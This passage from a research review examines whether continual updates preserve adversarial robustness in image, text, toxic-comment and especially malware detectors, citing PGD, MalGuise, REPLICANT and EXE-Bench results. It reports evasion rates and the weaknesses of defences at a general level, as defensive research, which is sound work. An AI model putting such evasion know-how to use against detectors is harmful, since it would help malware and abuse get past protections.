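SHIELD's average accuracy under AutoAttack was much higher than Double Gradient Projection's, at 60.9% compared with 36.6% on Split-CIFAR100 and 56.2% compared with 32.1% on a similar test with larger photographs. Krukowski and colleagues copied the competing figures from Ru and colleagues and used a different network for Split-CIFAR100, so some of the gap on that test may not come from how the methods handle updates.

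SHIELD also seems to forget very little. On rotated digits, one version finished with 98.3% clean accuracy and a backward transfer of −0.08. The published table gives the other methods' backward transfer as fractions, but SHIELD's is presumably in percentage points, since a fraction of −0.08 would imply an initial accuracy of about 106%.

In these tests, the model was given the task that each image came from. A malware detector built this way would have a set of weights for each period and would have to choose which one to use for each file. The file's arrival date is not enough to make that choice, because old malware keeps circulating. Running every set and flagging a file if any of them classifies it as malware would accumulate false alarms.

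### Language tasks and changing attacks

In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked with text rather than images. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on six tasks in sequence, including recognising anger in tweets and writing headlines. Their method, AdvCL, trains on worst-case changes to the numerical representation of the text. It also shifts new inputs towards the average representation of the previous task and trains on the shifted inputs. A third component stops the model from fitting the current task's average too closely.

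Liu and colleagues mainly wanted stable learning, but they also tested the final models under five attacks. The average performance score rose from 37.5 with ordinary sequential training to 44.2 with AdvCL, and forgetting under attack fell from 8.8 to 2.8 points. The familiar method of training on worst-case changes accounted for most of both improvements, achieving 43.2 and 4.0 on its own.

The component that shifts new inputs towards the previous task resembles the alignment in adversarial domain adaptation. Used alone, it raised performance under attack to 39.3 and cut forgetting to 5.1 points. This is only weak evidence that alignment can help robustness, because the component also trains on altered inputs, which could explain the gain on its own.

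In continual adversarial training, the attacks change while the data stay the same. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) trained an image classifier against three attacks in sequence. Its resistance to the earlier attacks weakened as it learned to resist the later ones. So a model can lose robustness through an update even when the update is adversarial training.

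DDeR freezes a large image model and adds several small trainable modules. For each new attack, it also adds a router that sets how the modules are combined. During deployment, the attack that altered an image is unknown, so another network selects the router. To train that network without storing old images, DDeR keeps only the mean and covariance of the features seen under each attack.

After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DDeR classified 60.7% to 64.1% of images correctly under each attack, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for SSEAT, an earlier method that replays stored examples. In a separate sequence of five attacks, removing the network that chooses the router lowered accuracy from 67–70% to 56–64%. Accuracy therefore depends on the choice of router, and an attacker who knows about it would have an obvious target. The attacks in these sequences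 are standard ones, not designed specifically to cause a wrong choice.

DDeR might suit the problem that Li, Akil and Bertino found with AdvDA, where training against PGD gave no protection from MalGuise, and training against MalGuise gave none from PGD. Using a separate router for each attack would be an alternative to running two detectors side by side. But malware would also drift while the attacks changed, and the network that selects the router could easily mistake new malware for a new attack.

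### A toxic-text detector that learns new disguises

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that labels comments toxic or harmless. People who post abuse disguise it with odd spellings and other changes, and a detector trained on one disguise often misses the next. Kang and colleagues altered comments from a public dataset in nine ways. Seven change the wording or characters, and two surround the comment with extra text. They then updated the detector on each type in turn, using 2,584 training comments per type.

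Existing detectors, which had never trained on this collection, averaged only 55% to 65% accuracy on the altered comments. The next table gives accuracy after the first and last updates, averaged over four orderings of the nine types. After the last update, the test covers all nine types.

| | After the first type | After all nine types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 84.2% | 78.3% |
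| EWC | 84.7% | 79.3% |
| GEM | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| Training on all types at once | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| ContiGuard | 87.2% | 86.5% |

Ordinary updates make a detector less resistant to earlier disguises, and standard continual-learning methods recover little of that resistance. ContiGuard keeps nearly all of its accuracy. It stores a few old comments and trains the updated detector to represent them as the old one did. It also encourages the detector to rely on features that separate the two classes. It uses a large language model to infer the probable meaning of a disguised comment, then gives the detector both the comment and the inferred meaning.

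The language model's help matters most. Final accuracy falls to 82.0% without it, compared with 84.7% without the stored comments. This makes sense because the language model can recover the same meaning from different disguises, which leaves the detector less to learn and less to forget. The updates never change the language model's weights, so much of the robustness carries over.

ContiGuard is the closest of these methods to an abuse detector in use, but the comments in its test do not drift; only their disguises change. Kang and colleagues also prepared the altered comments in advance, so the results show whether the detector still recognises known disguises, not whether someone could find a new one by probing the updated detector. They report accuracy rather than detection at a fixed false-positive rate. ContiGuard also outperformed the other continual-learning methods on disguised comments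 that people had really written.

The jailbreak detector of Piet and colleagues, by contrast, was studied on prompts that changed naturally over ten months, but nobody tailored them to the detector. Applying ContiGuard's sequence of disguises to those dated prompts would test drift and evasion together. It would also show whether weekly retraining on new prompts makes the detector lose its resistance to old disguises.

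### Robustness built into a malware detector's form

The monotone detectors that Herzog and colleagues tested caught all the attacked malware in every month. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains why such a result can hold regardless of the weights that training produces.

They start from the list of changes that an attacker can make to a program. Write P ≤ P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′. Suppose the feature mapping φ has the property that none of the changes ever lowers a feature, and suppose the classifier f never gives a lower score when a feature rises. If the detector flags P at threshold τ, then

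f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ

and it also flags P′. The attacker may make as many changes as they like, so the guarantee needs no ε.

This argument doesn't depend on the particular weights or threshold, so the guarantee survives retraining as long as each new model is monotone. In the first example, the original four-feature detector and its two updated versions have no negative weights, so an attacker who can only raise features can't lower the score of any of them. This is true even though one update made the detector weaker against an attacker who could also lower features.

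Retraining can still change which malware the guarantee covers. The guarantee is only that if the detector catches a file before an attacker alters it, it will also catch the altered version. If an updated detector misses the unaltered file, the guarantee doesn't apply to that file. The guarantee also fails if attackers learn to lower a feature's value, or if the detector's owner adds a feature whose value they can lower. Gimenez and colleagues therefore make the guarantee conditional on an up-to-date analysis of what attackers can do.

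They did not retrain their detectors over time, but they measured how much the constraint reduces detection performance on Windows malware. They selected 40 features that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections in the file. They compared these with the standard EMBER features, which include proportions that an attacker can lower by adding other content. They ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. The table shows the share of files for which all eight attacks failed, and the AUC, which is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

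| | 40 features, AUC | 40 features, resisted | EMBER, AUC | EMBER, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

With the EMBER features, the monotone models were less robust than the ordinary ones because the attacks could lower some of the feature values. The constraint on the classifier doesn't help unless attacks can only raise those values. With the 40 selected features, even the ordinary models resisted nearly all the attacks, so most of the robustness in this test came from the choice of features. The constraint guaranteed the robustness that the ordinary models had only shown in testing, but it lowered AUC by 16 to 21 points.

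Gimenez and colleagues reduce the loss in detection performance by learning suitable features from examples of attacks. When an attack replaces one system function with an equivalent, the count of each function changes but their sum stays the same, so a detector can safely use the sum. Their method, ERDALT, trains a linear layer to find such combinations and puts a monotone network on top. Its AUC was 93.0% on the EMBER features, and the attacks failed on 96.0% of the files.

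This version is robust only to the kinds of change that appear in its training examples. If the list of changes is complete and the linear layer never maps one of them to a decrease, the guarantee holds again. Every retraining has to preserve that property, and the list has to be extended for every new attack. ERDALT therefore improves detection but loses part of what makes monotone detectors attractive for updates.

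### From new tasks to gradual drift

These methods preserve robustness under different kinds of change. The table shows what each experiment varied. Only Gimenez and colleagues experimented on malware, and their monotone detectors are in the last row.

| | What changes from one update to the next | What the final test checks | Two classes throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Gradient Projection, FLAIR, SHIELD | The images, and usually their classes | Robustness on old and new tasks | No |
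| AdvCL | The language task | Robustness on old and new tasks | No |
| DDeR | The attack | Resistance to old and new attacks | No |
| ContiGuard | The disguise | Recognition of old and new disguises | Yes |
| Monotone detectors | Nothing (no updates) | Resistance to eight attacks | Yes |

Preserving old outputs does no harm in the image experiments, because a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog after the model has learned about lorries. A malware detector, however, may need to change its old outputs. The original four-feature detector wrongly flagged the benign file (0, 1, 1, 1), and both updates in the first example corrected that error. Double Gradient Projection would try to preserve the file's score of 0.5, which would also preserve the false alarm. The problem would be worse in real drift, where the correct label for the same features can change.

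A two-class detector also has no new classes to keep apart from old ones, since every update contains both malicious and benign files. FLAIR's first term, which leaves the old classes' scores alone, would therefore have nothing to separate. Its third term carries over easily. The owner could apply it only to malicious files that the old detector caught both before and after an attack, so that the update would not copy the old detector's weaknesses. Robustness-congruent training similarly penalises the loss of robustness on individual inputs.

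Because malware drifts gradually, successive months of it have much more in common than successive groups of photographs do, so a detector's weights should need to change less. An antivirus company can also keep at least some of its old files, whereas in most of the image experiments little or no old data can be kept. The heavy losses of robustness in those experiments therefore don't reliably predict how much a monthly update would destroy.

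Double Gradient Projection, FLAIR, SHIELD and AdvCL all apply a robustness defence to the new data in every update and add protection for what the model learned earlier, so they do not make ordinary updates safe either. For an owner who already attacks each month's new malware, as in robust active learning, the extra protection is worth having only if it reduces the work or covers old malware that the monthly training neglects.

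FLAIR's third term would be worth testing directly on McFadden and colleagues' hardened Android detectors, because it needs only a copy of last month's detector and attacked versions of the files already in the update. The test would compare it with ordinary monthly updates and with robust active learning, running a new attack after each update and measuring the attack's success on old and new malware separately. If copying the old detector's response kept attack success low even when training used an attack that takes little compute, owners could use the more compute-heavy attacks only for occasional re-hardening.

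## Why most continual-learning research leaves robustness out

Before attacking AdvDA, Li, Akil and Bertino claim that neither it nor "any of the other continual-learning methods" takes adversarial robustness into account. The other methods they list for keeping Windows malware detectors up to date are rules for choosing which new files to label, cold starts and warm starts. For research on malware drift, the claim was nearly correct in early 2026. The main exception, McFadden and colleagues' study of hardened Android detectors, is also from 2026.

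Double Gradient Projection, FLAIR and SHIELD all try to preserve robustness from one task to the next, so the claim is wrong about continual learning as a whole. Krukowski and colleagues write, more accurately, that researchers have largely studied continual learning and robustness separately, with a few attempts to combine them.

### What the malware papers measure

Chen and colleagues measured F1, missed malware and false alarms for their Android active-learning method, which later teams often use as a baseline. In their discussion, they say evasion attacks threaten every detector based on machine learning, including theirs, but they call this an open challenge for the field and beyond the scope of their paper.

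In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) tried to update detectors without new labels from analysts. Each month, the detector labels the new files and adds those it labeled with high confidence to its training data. On Android apps from July 2020 to the end of 2021, this raised the F1 of a model built from decision trees from 0.449 to 0.571 and cut the share of malware it missed from 65.6% to 56.6%. They also measured exposure, a running total of missed malware, but left robustness to future work, acknowledging that files altered to evade the detector could make the method less effective.

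They do report an "evasion success rate" of 6.6% to 9.8%, but this is the share of malware from unfamiliar families that a related classifier, trained to identify malware families, labelled benign. It doesn't measure evasion by altered files.

In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) combined continual learning with a small supply of labels. Their detector replays stored files, and analysts label between 50 and 250 new ones a month. The main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the months, which summarises performance over all thresholds. They also report detection rates with the false-positive rate fixed, at as low as 0.01% on one dataset.

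Amalapuram and colleagues tested what happens when many labels are wrong. In one Android experiment, the score for new malware fell from about 0.83 with 10% of labels wrong to 0.19 with 80% wrong, then recovered to about 0.85 after they retrained the detector on corrected labels. But they never altered a file to evade the detector. They also place adversarial attacks outside the paper's scope and plan to study robustness later.

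All three teams knew about evasion and decided not to test it. The only reason they give is that it was out of scope, so any deeper explanation is an inference from what they did.

### Shared measures and shared data

Most continual-learning research may leave robustness out because the field defines success as accuracy on unaltered data with little forgetting. Amalapuram and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that evaluation in continual learning focuses mainly on how well a model preserves what it learned earlier. If this is the cause, we would expect papers that reuse earlier benchmarks to leave robustness out too.

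Alam and colleagues took their main measures and both Android datasets from Chen and colleagues. Amalapuram and colleagues used the same two datasets and a Windows one, and compared their detector with Chen and colleagues' method. A new paper needs figures that readers can compare with earlier ones, and there were no earlier figures for attacks.

The form of the data probably mattered too. Amalapuram and colleagues worked from ready-made tables of features and never handled the programs, so they could not have run a program-level attack, although they could still have run a feature-space attack.

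However, these teams added measures beyond the conventional ones. Alam and colleagues added exposure, and Amalapuram and colleagues added wrong labels, running time and memory use. The shared benchmarks made it easy to leave attacks out, but authors could have included them.

### Image benchmarks and separate fields

Robustness tests seem to be less common in research on malware, which comes from attackers, than in research on images. Researchers working on images developed several methods for preserving robustness, while most work on malware drift ignored it. The lack of an attacker therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap, even though most continual-learning benchmarks are collections of images that nobody made to fool a classifier.

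A more likely reason for this pattern is that image researchers have standard attacks. They can run PGD or AutoAttack on a new model with common perturbation limits and compare the results with published ones. Malware researchers have to choose an attack, adapt it to their features and justify the choice.

Machine learning and security have separate journals and conferences, but this division does not explain the omission well, because security venues also publish detectors without testing them against tailored attacks. The NDSS paper that introduced AdvDA tested only encryption that was not tailored to the detector, and a journal on AI security and privacy accepted *SEED* without any attack tests. Some researchers also work in both areas. For example, Adrian Li and Elisa Bertino worked on both AdvDA and the later attacks against it.

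The evidence is stronger that researchers differ in how they think about altered data. Alam and colleagues created extra training examples by replacing some of a file's features with values from other files of the same class. They then ran the detector on the altered copies and discarded any it no longer labeled correctly. Adversarial training would keep those copies because they show where the detector fails.

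Alam and colleagues sensibly discarded these samples, because random replacements can produce a combination of features that no longer represents malware, and wrong labels can accumulate over months of self-training. They also measured how often the replacements made the detector misclassify a sample it had classified correctly, and found that stronger changes did so more often. This is in effect a simple robustness test that uses random changes instead of ones chosen by an attacker, but they used it only to decide how to generate training data.

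### Computing time and labels

Adversarial training makes every update take more computation, as the AdvDA experiments showed. That would be an understandable reason for leaving robustness out, though none of the three papers gives it.

If the time and computation needed for adversarial training were the main obstacle, though, we would expect researchers to measure robustness even if they didn't improve it. Attacking a finished detector requires no adversarial training, and a feature-space attack is usually quick. None of the three teams measured robustness either.

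Continual-learning studies also had computing time to spare. Amalapuram and colleagues report total training times of 9 to 24 minutes, depending on the dataset and the share of labels. Alam and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings for each method on most of their datasets, and accepted longer training in return for better accuracy. The computation required is a better explanation for the lack of program-level attacks, which may have to rebuild each file and query the detector many times.

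To reduce forgetting, *SEED* uses GPM, which Ru and colleagues extended into Double Gradient Projection, a method for preserving robustness. The GPM step took less than half a second in total. GPM preserved a good deal of robustness in the image experiments, so it might do the same for a hardened malware detector, but Amalapuram and colleagues did not harden theirs.

A shortage of labels is a problem for updates in general, but adversarial training need not make it worse. Li, Akil and Bertino call the work of labelling the main obstacle to retraining, since an expert has to take the malware apart or run it in an isolated environment. Amalapuram and colleagues put an analyst's capacity at about 80 files a day. Adversarial training can reuse existing labels, because if an alteration leaves a malicious program working as before, the altered copy is still malicious. Robust active learning, for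 example, needed no more new labels than ordinary active learning.

Labels are a bigger obstacle when a detector labels its own training files. If it mistakes a malicious file for a benign one, training on attacked copies of that file would reinforce the mistake. The difficulty of labeling therefore explains the lack of robustness work better for *ADAPT* than for the work of Chen and colleagues or *SEED*, in which analysts label the new files chosen for training.

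### The assumption that drift includes evasion

All three papers count evasion among the causes of drift. Chen and colleagues mention authors who modify their apps to avoid detection, and Alam and colleagues call the changing behaviour of malware the main cause of drift. In its threat model, *SEED* attributes malware drift to new variants that attackers write to evade detection without knowing the detector's algorithm or training data. A researcher could conclude that a test on several years of real malware already covers evasion.

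None of the papers concludes that drift covers evasion, and their discussions suggest that this belief isn't why they leave robustness out. They list evasion attacks as a separate, unsolved problem, which they would have no reason to do if the researchers believed that drift covered them. The researchers seem to recognise that past malware contains attempts to evade other detectors, while an attacker could tailor new malware to the detectors they propose.

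*ADAPT* even accounts for attackers in its starting thresholds, which require a confidence of at least 0.96 to label a new file benign but only 0.63 to 0.70 to label one malicious. Alam and colleagues explain that evasive malware can look benign, whereas developers of benign apps have no reason to avoid detection. But they tested these thresholds only on natural drift, not on files altered to exceed the benign threshold.

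The datasets also leave out some real evasion. For their collection of apps from 2019 to 2021, Chen and colleagues sampled malware that more than 15 antivirus engines had flagged and benign apps that none had flagged. This makes the labels more reliable but excludes malware that only a few engines flagged, and it could label malware that evaded every engine as benign. Some apps that were evasive at first will still be in the collection because the engines detected them later. Alam and colleagues and Amalapuram and colleagues both used apps from this collection, on which good results under drift are weak evidence of robustness to evasion.

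### The case for studying drift alone

Researchers often have good reason to study one problem at a time. Someone comparing two methods of choosing files for analysts needs to hold everything else constant. If an attack defeats the detector with either method, adding the attack to the experiment does not help to decide between the methods.

Herzog and colleagues' attack never failed against Chen and colleagues' classifier, even after monthly updates. None of the detectors in the three papers had been adversarially trained, so they probably had little robustness for an update to preserve or destroy.

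Drift was also a serious problem without an attacker. The version of *ADAPT* that was most accurate on the recent Android apps still missed more than half of the malware, so most malware authors would not have needed to alter anything to evade detection. With 50 labels a month, Chen and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.89 on older apps, compared with about 0.99 when there is no drift. They call closing this gap a valuable open problem in its own right.

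If researchers were deliberately addressing drift before robustness, attack tests should follow once the updates work reasonably well, and they have begun to. Li, Akil and Bertino attacked AdvDA the year after it was presented at NDSS, and McFadden and colleagues hardened and attacked Chen and colleagues' classifier three years after it was published. This explanation and the shared benchmarks fit the papers better than cost or a belief that drift already covers evasion.

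But studying drift alone can hide differences that matter to a detector's owner. If McFadden and colleagues had reported only F1, ordinary and robust active learning would have looked nearly equal for hardened detectors, even though attacks succeeded at very different rates. Leaving attacks out is reasonable when a paper compares ways of adapting ordinary detectors, but not when it recommends an update procedure for hardened ones.

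None of the three papers argues that feature-space attacks are unrealistic, which could be another defense of the omission. If that were the reason, we would expect teams with access to the programs to run program-level attacks instead. Chen and colleagues extracted features from the apps themselves but still ran no attacks.

Alam and colleagues also trained on altered copies that, they acknowledge, may not represent valid files. They checked only that the correlations between features stayed similar. Their choice does not fully answer the objection, because examples that no program could produce can still be useful for training, but a test of resistance to real attackers depends on changes those attackers could make.

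## Which attacks should count as the test

PGD evaded the undefended AdvDA every time, while MalGuise evaded it 12.9% of the time. A researcher who ran only one of these attacks would conclude that domain adaptation leaves a detector either defenceless or fairly robust, depending on the attack.

Whether an update does harm can also depend on the choice of attack. The harmful update in the first four-feature example made the detector easier to evade for an attacker who can lower features, but not for one who can only add code, which raises them.

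### What a feature-space test can establish

Li, Akil and Bertino used PGD partly because researchers had tested all existing defences for domain-adapted models against it, which makes results comparable. PGD is also fast. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.002 seconds per altered file for PGD and 45 seconds for AIMED, a program-level attack that checks in an isolated environment whether each altered Windows program still works.

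The main argument for PGD is that it tests the worst case. Let S be the set of feature vectors that PGD may search around a malicious file, and let D be the set of vectors that a real attacker could produce by altering the program. If D lies inside S, then

worst loss over D ≤ worst loss over S

A detector that withstands everything in S therefore withstands the real attacker too, and nobody has to work out what D contains.

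For malware, however, D usually doesn't lie inside S. PGD's limit keeps every feature close to its original value, but Gimenez and colleagues point out that an attacker can change almost any static feature by bloating the program with useless content. Most of S also lies outside D. In the AdvDA test, each pixel's brightness represents a byte's value, so the limit of 2/255 lets byte values change by up to about two. Making such changes throughout a program would corrupt its headers and instructions. PGD's perfect score proves that harmful images exist very close to the original ones, but not that any working program produces them. In the KronoDroid study, the rules that kept altered vectors valid removed every change SPSA made to static features.

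Within S, a feature-space attack may also fail to find the worst case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tested eight Android detectors with full knowledge of each model. In earlier tests of one hardened detector, PAD-SMA, none of 15 gradient-based attacks had succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on changes. The paper's new attack, designed for features that can only be 0 or 1, succeeded 94.56% of the time, and 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changed features. Many older attacks compute fractional changes and then round them, which can undo the attack. A better rounding method alone raised one existing attack's success rate against an ordinary network from 49.45% to 100%.

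PGD also can't serve as a common test for all malware detectors. It needs gradients, which decision trees don't have, so a tester has to attack a substitute model and hope that the same changes fool the trees. Behavioural detectors pose a different problem. In *How to train your antivirus*, Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) worked on a commercial model that reads reports of what a program did when it ran. They could not apply standard adversarial training directly, so they hardened the model through changes to the programs instead.

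### Hardening with files that could not exist

PGD could still be useful if training against it protected a detector from adversarial malware that still runs. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on malware, botnet traffic and text.

A random forest still caught 76.25% of the malware it had detected before the AIMED attack altered the files. It was then retrained on altered versions of 1,500 malicious files, using a different attack each time.

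| Attack used for retraining | Respects known feature constraints? | Altered malware caught under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | No | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | Rarely (2% of files) | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | Yes | 75.75% |
| AIMED | Yes, and the programs work | 95.24% |

Only AIMED's own files helped. Using 6,000 files from the feature-space attacks instead of 1,500 made no difference.

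Botnet traffic gave the opposite result. The realistic attack there, FENCE, changes features while keeping them within the constraints of real traffic. Before hardening, the three detectors caught 0%, 71% and 85% of the traffic altered by FENCE. After adversarial training with PGD, all three caught 100%, although none of the PGD examples satisfied the constraints. On text, training with misspelled words gave some protection against attacks that substitute synonyms, but much less than training with synonyms did.

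Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the changes. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved the features in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97 (1 means identical directions). Both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one port. In the malware data, the similarity between PGD and AIMED was only 0.39, and AIMED's changes were about 2,000 times as large as PGD's, relative to the distance to the nearest benign file.

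That gap in size makes the malware experiment a poor test of whether realism itself matters. PGD might have helped more with changes as large as AIMED's. Dyrmishi and colleagues also computed the PGD examples against a separate neural network, because a random forest has no gradients. If the forest already classified most of those examples correctly, training on them would have changed it little. The results do show that examples can be useful for hardening without satisfying the constraints, as in the botnet data, and that satisfying the constraints doesn't guarantee useful hardening, as with MoEvA2. The changes made to the training examples need to resemble those made by the later attack.

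Later work supports the same conclusion. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) varied the data, features, models and training settings of Android detectors. Training on realizable examples, meaning ones that a working app could produce, helped preserve clean accuracy but improved robustness only under some conditions. Robustness depended more on how closely the features changed in training matched those changed by the attack than on how smooth the decision boundary was. This is consistent with PGD training failing to protect AdvDA from MalGuise.

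Even a detector hardened with working programs can remain vulnerable to a different attack. McFadden and colleagues hardened their seven Android detectors with APG as well as with REPLICANT. Both attacks add code from the same collection of benign fragments, but APG always chooses the fragment that looks best at that moment, so it produces much less varied training files. After hardening with APG, a new APG attack succeeded on 35.6% of the malware, and a new REPLICANT attack on 62.4%. The gap was especially large for the random forest, which APG evaded 7.8% of the time and REPLICANT 77.4%. After hardening with REPLICANT, both attacks succeeded on less than 17% of the malware.

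Altered programs that still work are also slow to produce. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) trained detectors that read raw bytes on such programs. In that line of work, the fastest published method considered in *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files. An owner who updates a detector monthly might manage that, but not with many different attacks.

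### Weak attacks on working programs

A successful program-level attack proves a weakness that a real attacker could use, so it counts for more than a successful PGD attack. A failed one is harder to interpret. Before any hardening, APG succeeded on only 25.2% of the malware that the neural detector DRMD had caught. REPLICANT succeeded on 90.2% with the same code fragments, number of queries and information about the detector, so a tester who used only APG would have thought DRMD fairly robust.

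McFadden and colleagues also tried choosing the fragments at random. Across all their black-box tests, random choice succeeded on 59.4% of the malware, about as often as two published attacks (61.5% and 56.6%). Those two attacks therefore owed their success mostly to the available fragments, so McFadden and colleagues treat their own success rates as specific to the fragments they used, not as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve.

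Knowing more about the detector doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues list four common mistakes in evaluating robustness, one of which is assuming that a perfect-knowledge attack is the worst case. Another is reporting a hardened model's robustness without comparing it with the same model before hardening. That mistake would be serious in the AdvDA study, because without the comparison, MalGuise's low success against the models trained with PGD would look like successful hardening.

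A real attacker also has to evade a whole product, which may contain several detectors. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a system with three stages: known signatures, a static model, and a behavioural model for files the static model is unsure about. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more often. A file that the static model confidently scores as benign never reaches the behavioural model, so settings that saved computation by ending more analyses early gave attackers more opportunities. Training later stages on fewer files weakened those stages further.

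Updating the static model can thus change how easily malware evades the whole product, because it changes which files go on to the behavioural stage. Attacking only the static model, with either PGD or MalGuise, would miss this effect. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues could not test every route because they had no effective attack tools for the behavioural stage.

### Thirty Windows detectors under the same attacks

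Detectors are often hard to compare because each team uses its own data and attacks. EXE-Bench, published in July 2026, avoids this problem. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues trained 30 static Windows detectors on the same files from the EMBER 2017 collection. They split about 750,000 files into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They set the thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%, except in detectors whose robustness guarantees depend on a majority vote.

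The time test ran the detectors, without updating them, on programs dated from January 2019 to April 2022, divided into ten four-month periods. The score is the average F1 over those periods, weighted by the number of files in each.

To test robustness, the team attacked 5,000 programs from the original test set in three ways, all designed to keep the programs working. The weakest attack rewrites an obsolete header at the start of the file. A stronger one inserts up to 4,096 bytes before the program's main content, and the strongest adds sections taken from benign programs, sometimes totaling megabytes. Each attack could query the detector up to 500 times and had access to its scores. The team also tested each detector on the files altered to evade the others.

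They plotted the share of attacked files that each detector still caught against the number of bytes changed. The robustness score is the area under this curve, scaled so that a detector that catches everything scores 1. The table shows the six detectors without robustness guarantees.

| Detector | Input | F1 on fresh files | F1 over time | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | Features designed by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
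| BBDnn | 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv | 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv | 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-18 | Bytes arranged as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| AvastStyleConv | 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The EMBER model ranked first on fresh files, over time and under attack. It was slower than most neural networks because it has to extract features, but its speed score implies only about 0.14 seconds per file on an ordinary processor. Its robustness is consistent with Gimenez and colleagues' tests of boosted trees. But decision trees aren't robust in general, since REPLICANT evaded unhardened random forests on 93.3% of Android malware.

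NGramConv had the second-best score over time of all 30 detectors but almost no robustness, so a detector can perform well under drift and still be easy to evade.

The other 24 detectors were versions of the four raw-byte networks with certified defences. These detectors classify many noisy or partial copies of a file and take a majority vote, which can guarantee that small changes to the file won't alter the verdict. BBDnn's robustness fell from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.62 with these defences, and the certified versions of the other networks scored between 0.04 and 0.19. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues suggest that many of the partial copies contained only benign material added by the attack, so most of the votes were benign. They tested the certified versions only with files altered to evade other detectors, because direct attacks would have taken too much computation, so even these scores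 may overstate robustness.

BBDnn's high score may also overstate its robustness. It reads only 100 KB of each file, and the researchers note that much of the added content may fall outside that window. An attack designed with the window in mind could succeed more often.

The robustness scores also depend on the scale of the curve. It extends to changes of several megabytes, so a detector that withstood every change of a few kilobytes but failed on larger ones would score close to zero. The scores over time are similarly unbalanced because 43% of the dated files come from the final four months. Those dates come from the files themselves, and malware authors can forge them.

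EXE-Bench doesn't show how drift and attacks combine, because the attacked programs came from the same period as the training data. It also leaves out adversarially trained detectors, because training them would have taken too long. The results can help an owner choose a first detector, but not decide how to update it.

### Two findings about ResNet-18

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues advise strongly against using image-based detectors in production. But Li, Akil and Bertino partly attribute MalGuise's low success against AdvDA to ResNet-18, because training on photographs may have made it insensitive to small local changes.

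Ponte, Gibert and colleagues argue that arranging a program's bytes in rows to form an image puts unrelated parts of the program next to each other, so the image has no useful spatial structure. A solid block of altered bytes can then disrupt the patterns the network uses.

The team found that even the two weakest attacks broke ResNet-18, which is good evidence against the claim that it is naturally insensitive to local changes. Rewriting the old header is a small, local change that leaves the rest of the image where it was, which is exactly what Li, Akil and Bertino expect the network to ignore. The robustness score of 0.01 alone would not settle the question, since it could reflect failure only under very large additions.

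It doesn't refute the measured 12.9%, because the two tests differ in many other ways.

| | AdvDA under MalGuise | ResNet-18 in EXE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the program | Rearranged calls and added instructions, with at most 5% growth | Rewritten header, inserted bytes or added benign sections, up to megabytes |
| Training data | About 3,000 older malicious files, benign files and 500 newer files | About 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier |
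| Earlier training on photographs | Yes | None described |
| Adaptation to newer files | Yes | No |
| Malware attacked | Files from 2024 that all nine models caught | 5,000 unpacked programs from the original test set |
| Measure | Share of caught files that evade | Area under the detection curve |

Some of these differences favour AdvDA. Malware that all nine models caught is probably harder than average to disguise, and EXE-Bench did not filter its samples this way. The number of queries is a less likely explanation, since MalGuise had up to 240 search steps per file and the EXE-Bench attacks had 500 queries.

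MalConv's results suggest that a detector's relative robustness depends heavily on the type of attack. In EXE-Bench, MalConv was more robust than ResNet-18 (0.18 against 0.01). Under MalGuise the order was reversed, with over 90% of attacks succeeding against MalConv and 12.9% against AdvDA. Adaptation or training on photographs might instead explain the reversal.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same ResNet-18 on the same files with and without AdvDA's alignment term, then attacking each version from scratch with PGD, MalGuise and the three EXE-Bench attacks.

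If MalGuise succeeded much more often against the model without alignment, adaptation would explain some of AdvDA's resistance. The EXE-Bench attacks would then test whether that protection extends beyond MalGuise. If MalGuise rarely succeeded against either model but rewriting the header evaded both, the most likely explanation would be that MalGuise works poorly against image-based detectors. If both models withstood both attacks, training on photographs would be a strong candidate explanation, and repeating the experiment with a network never trained on photographs would test it.

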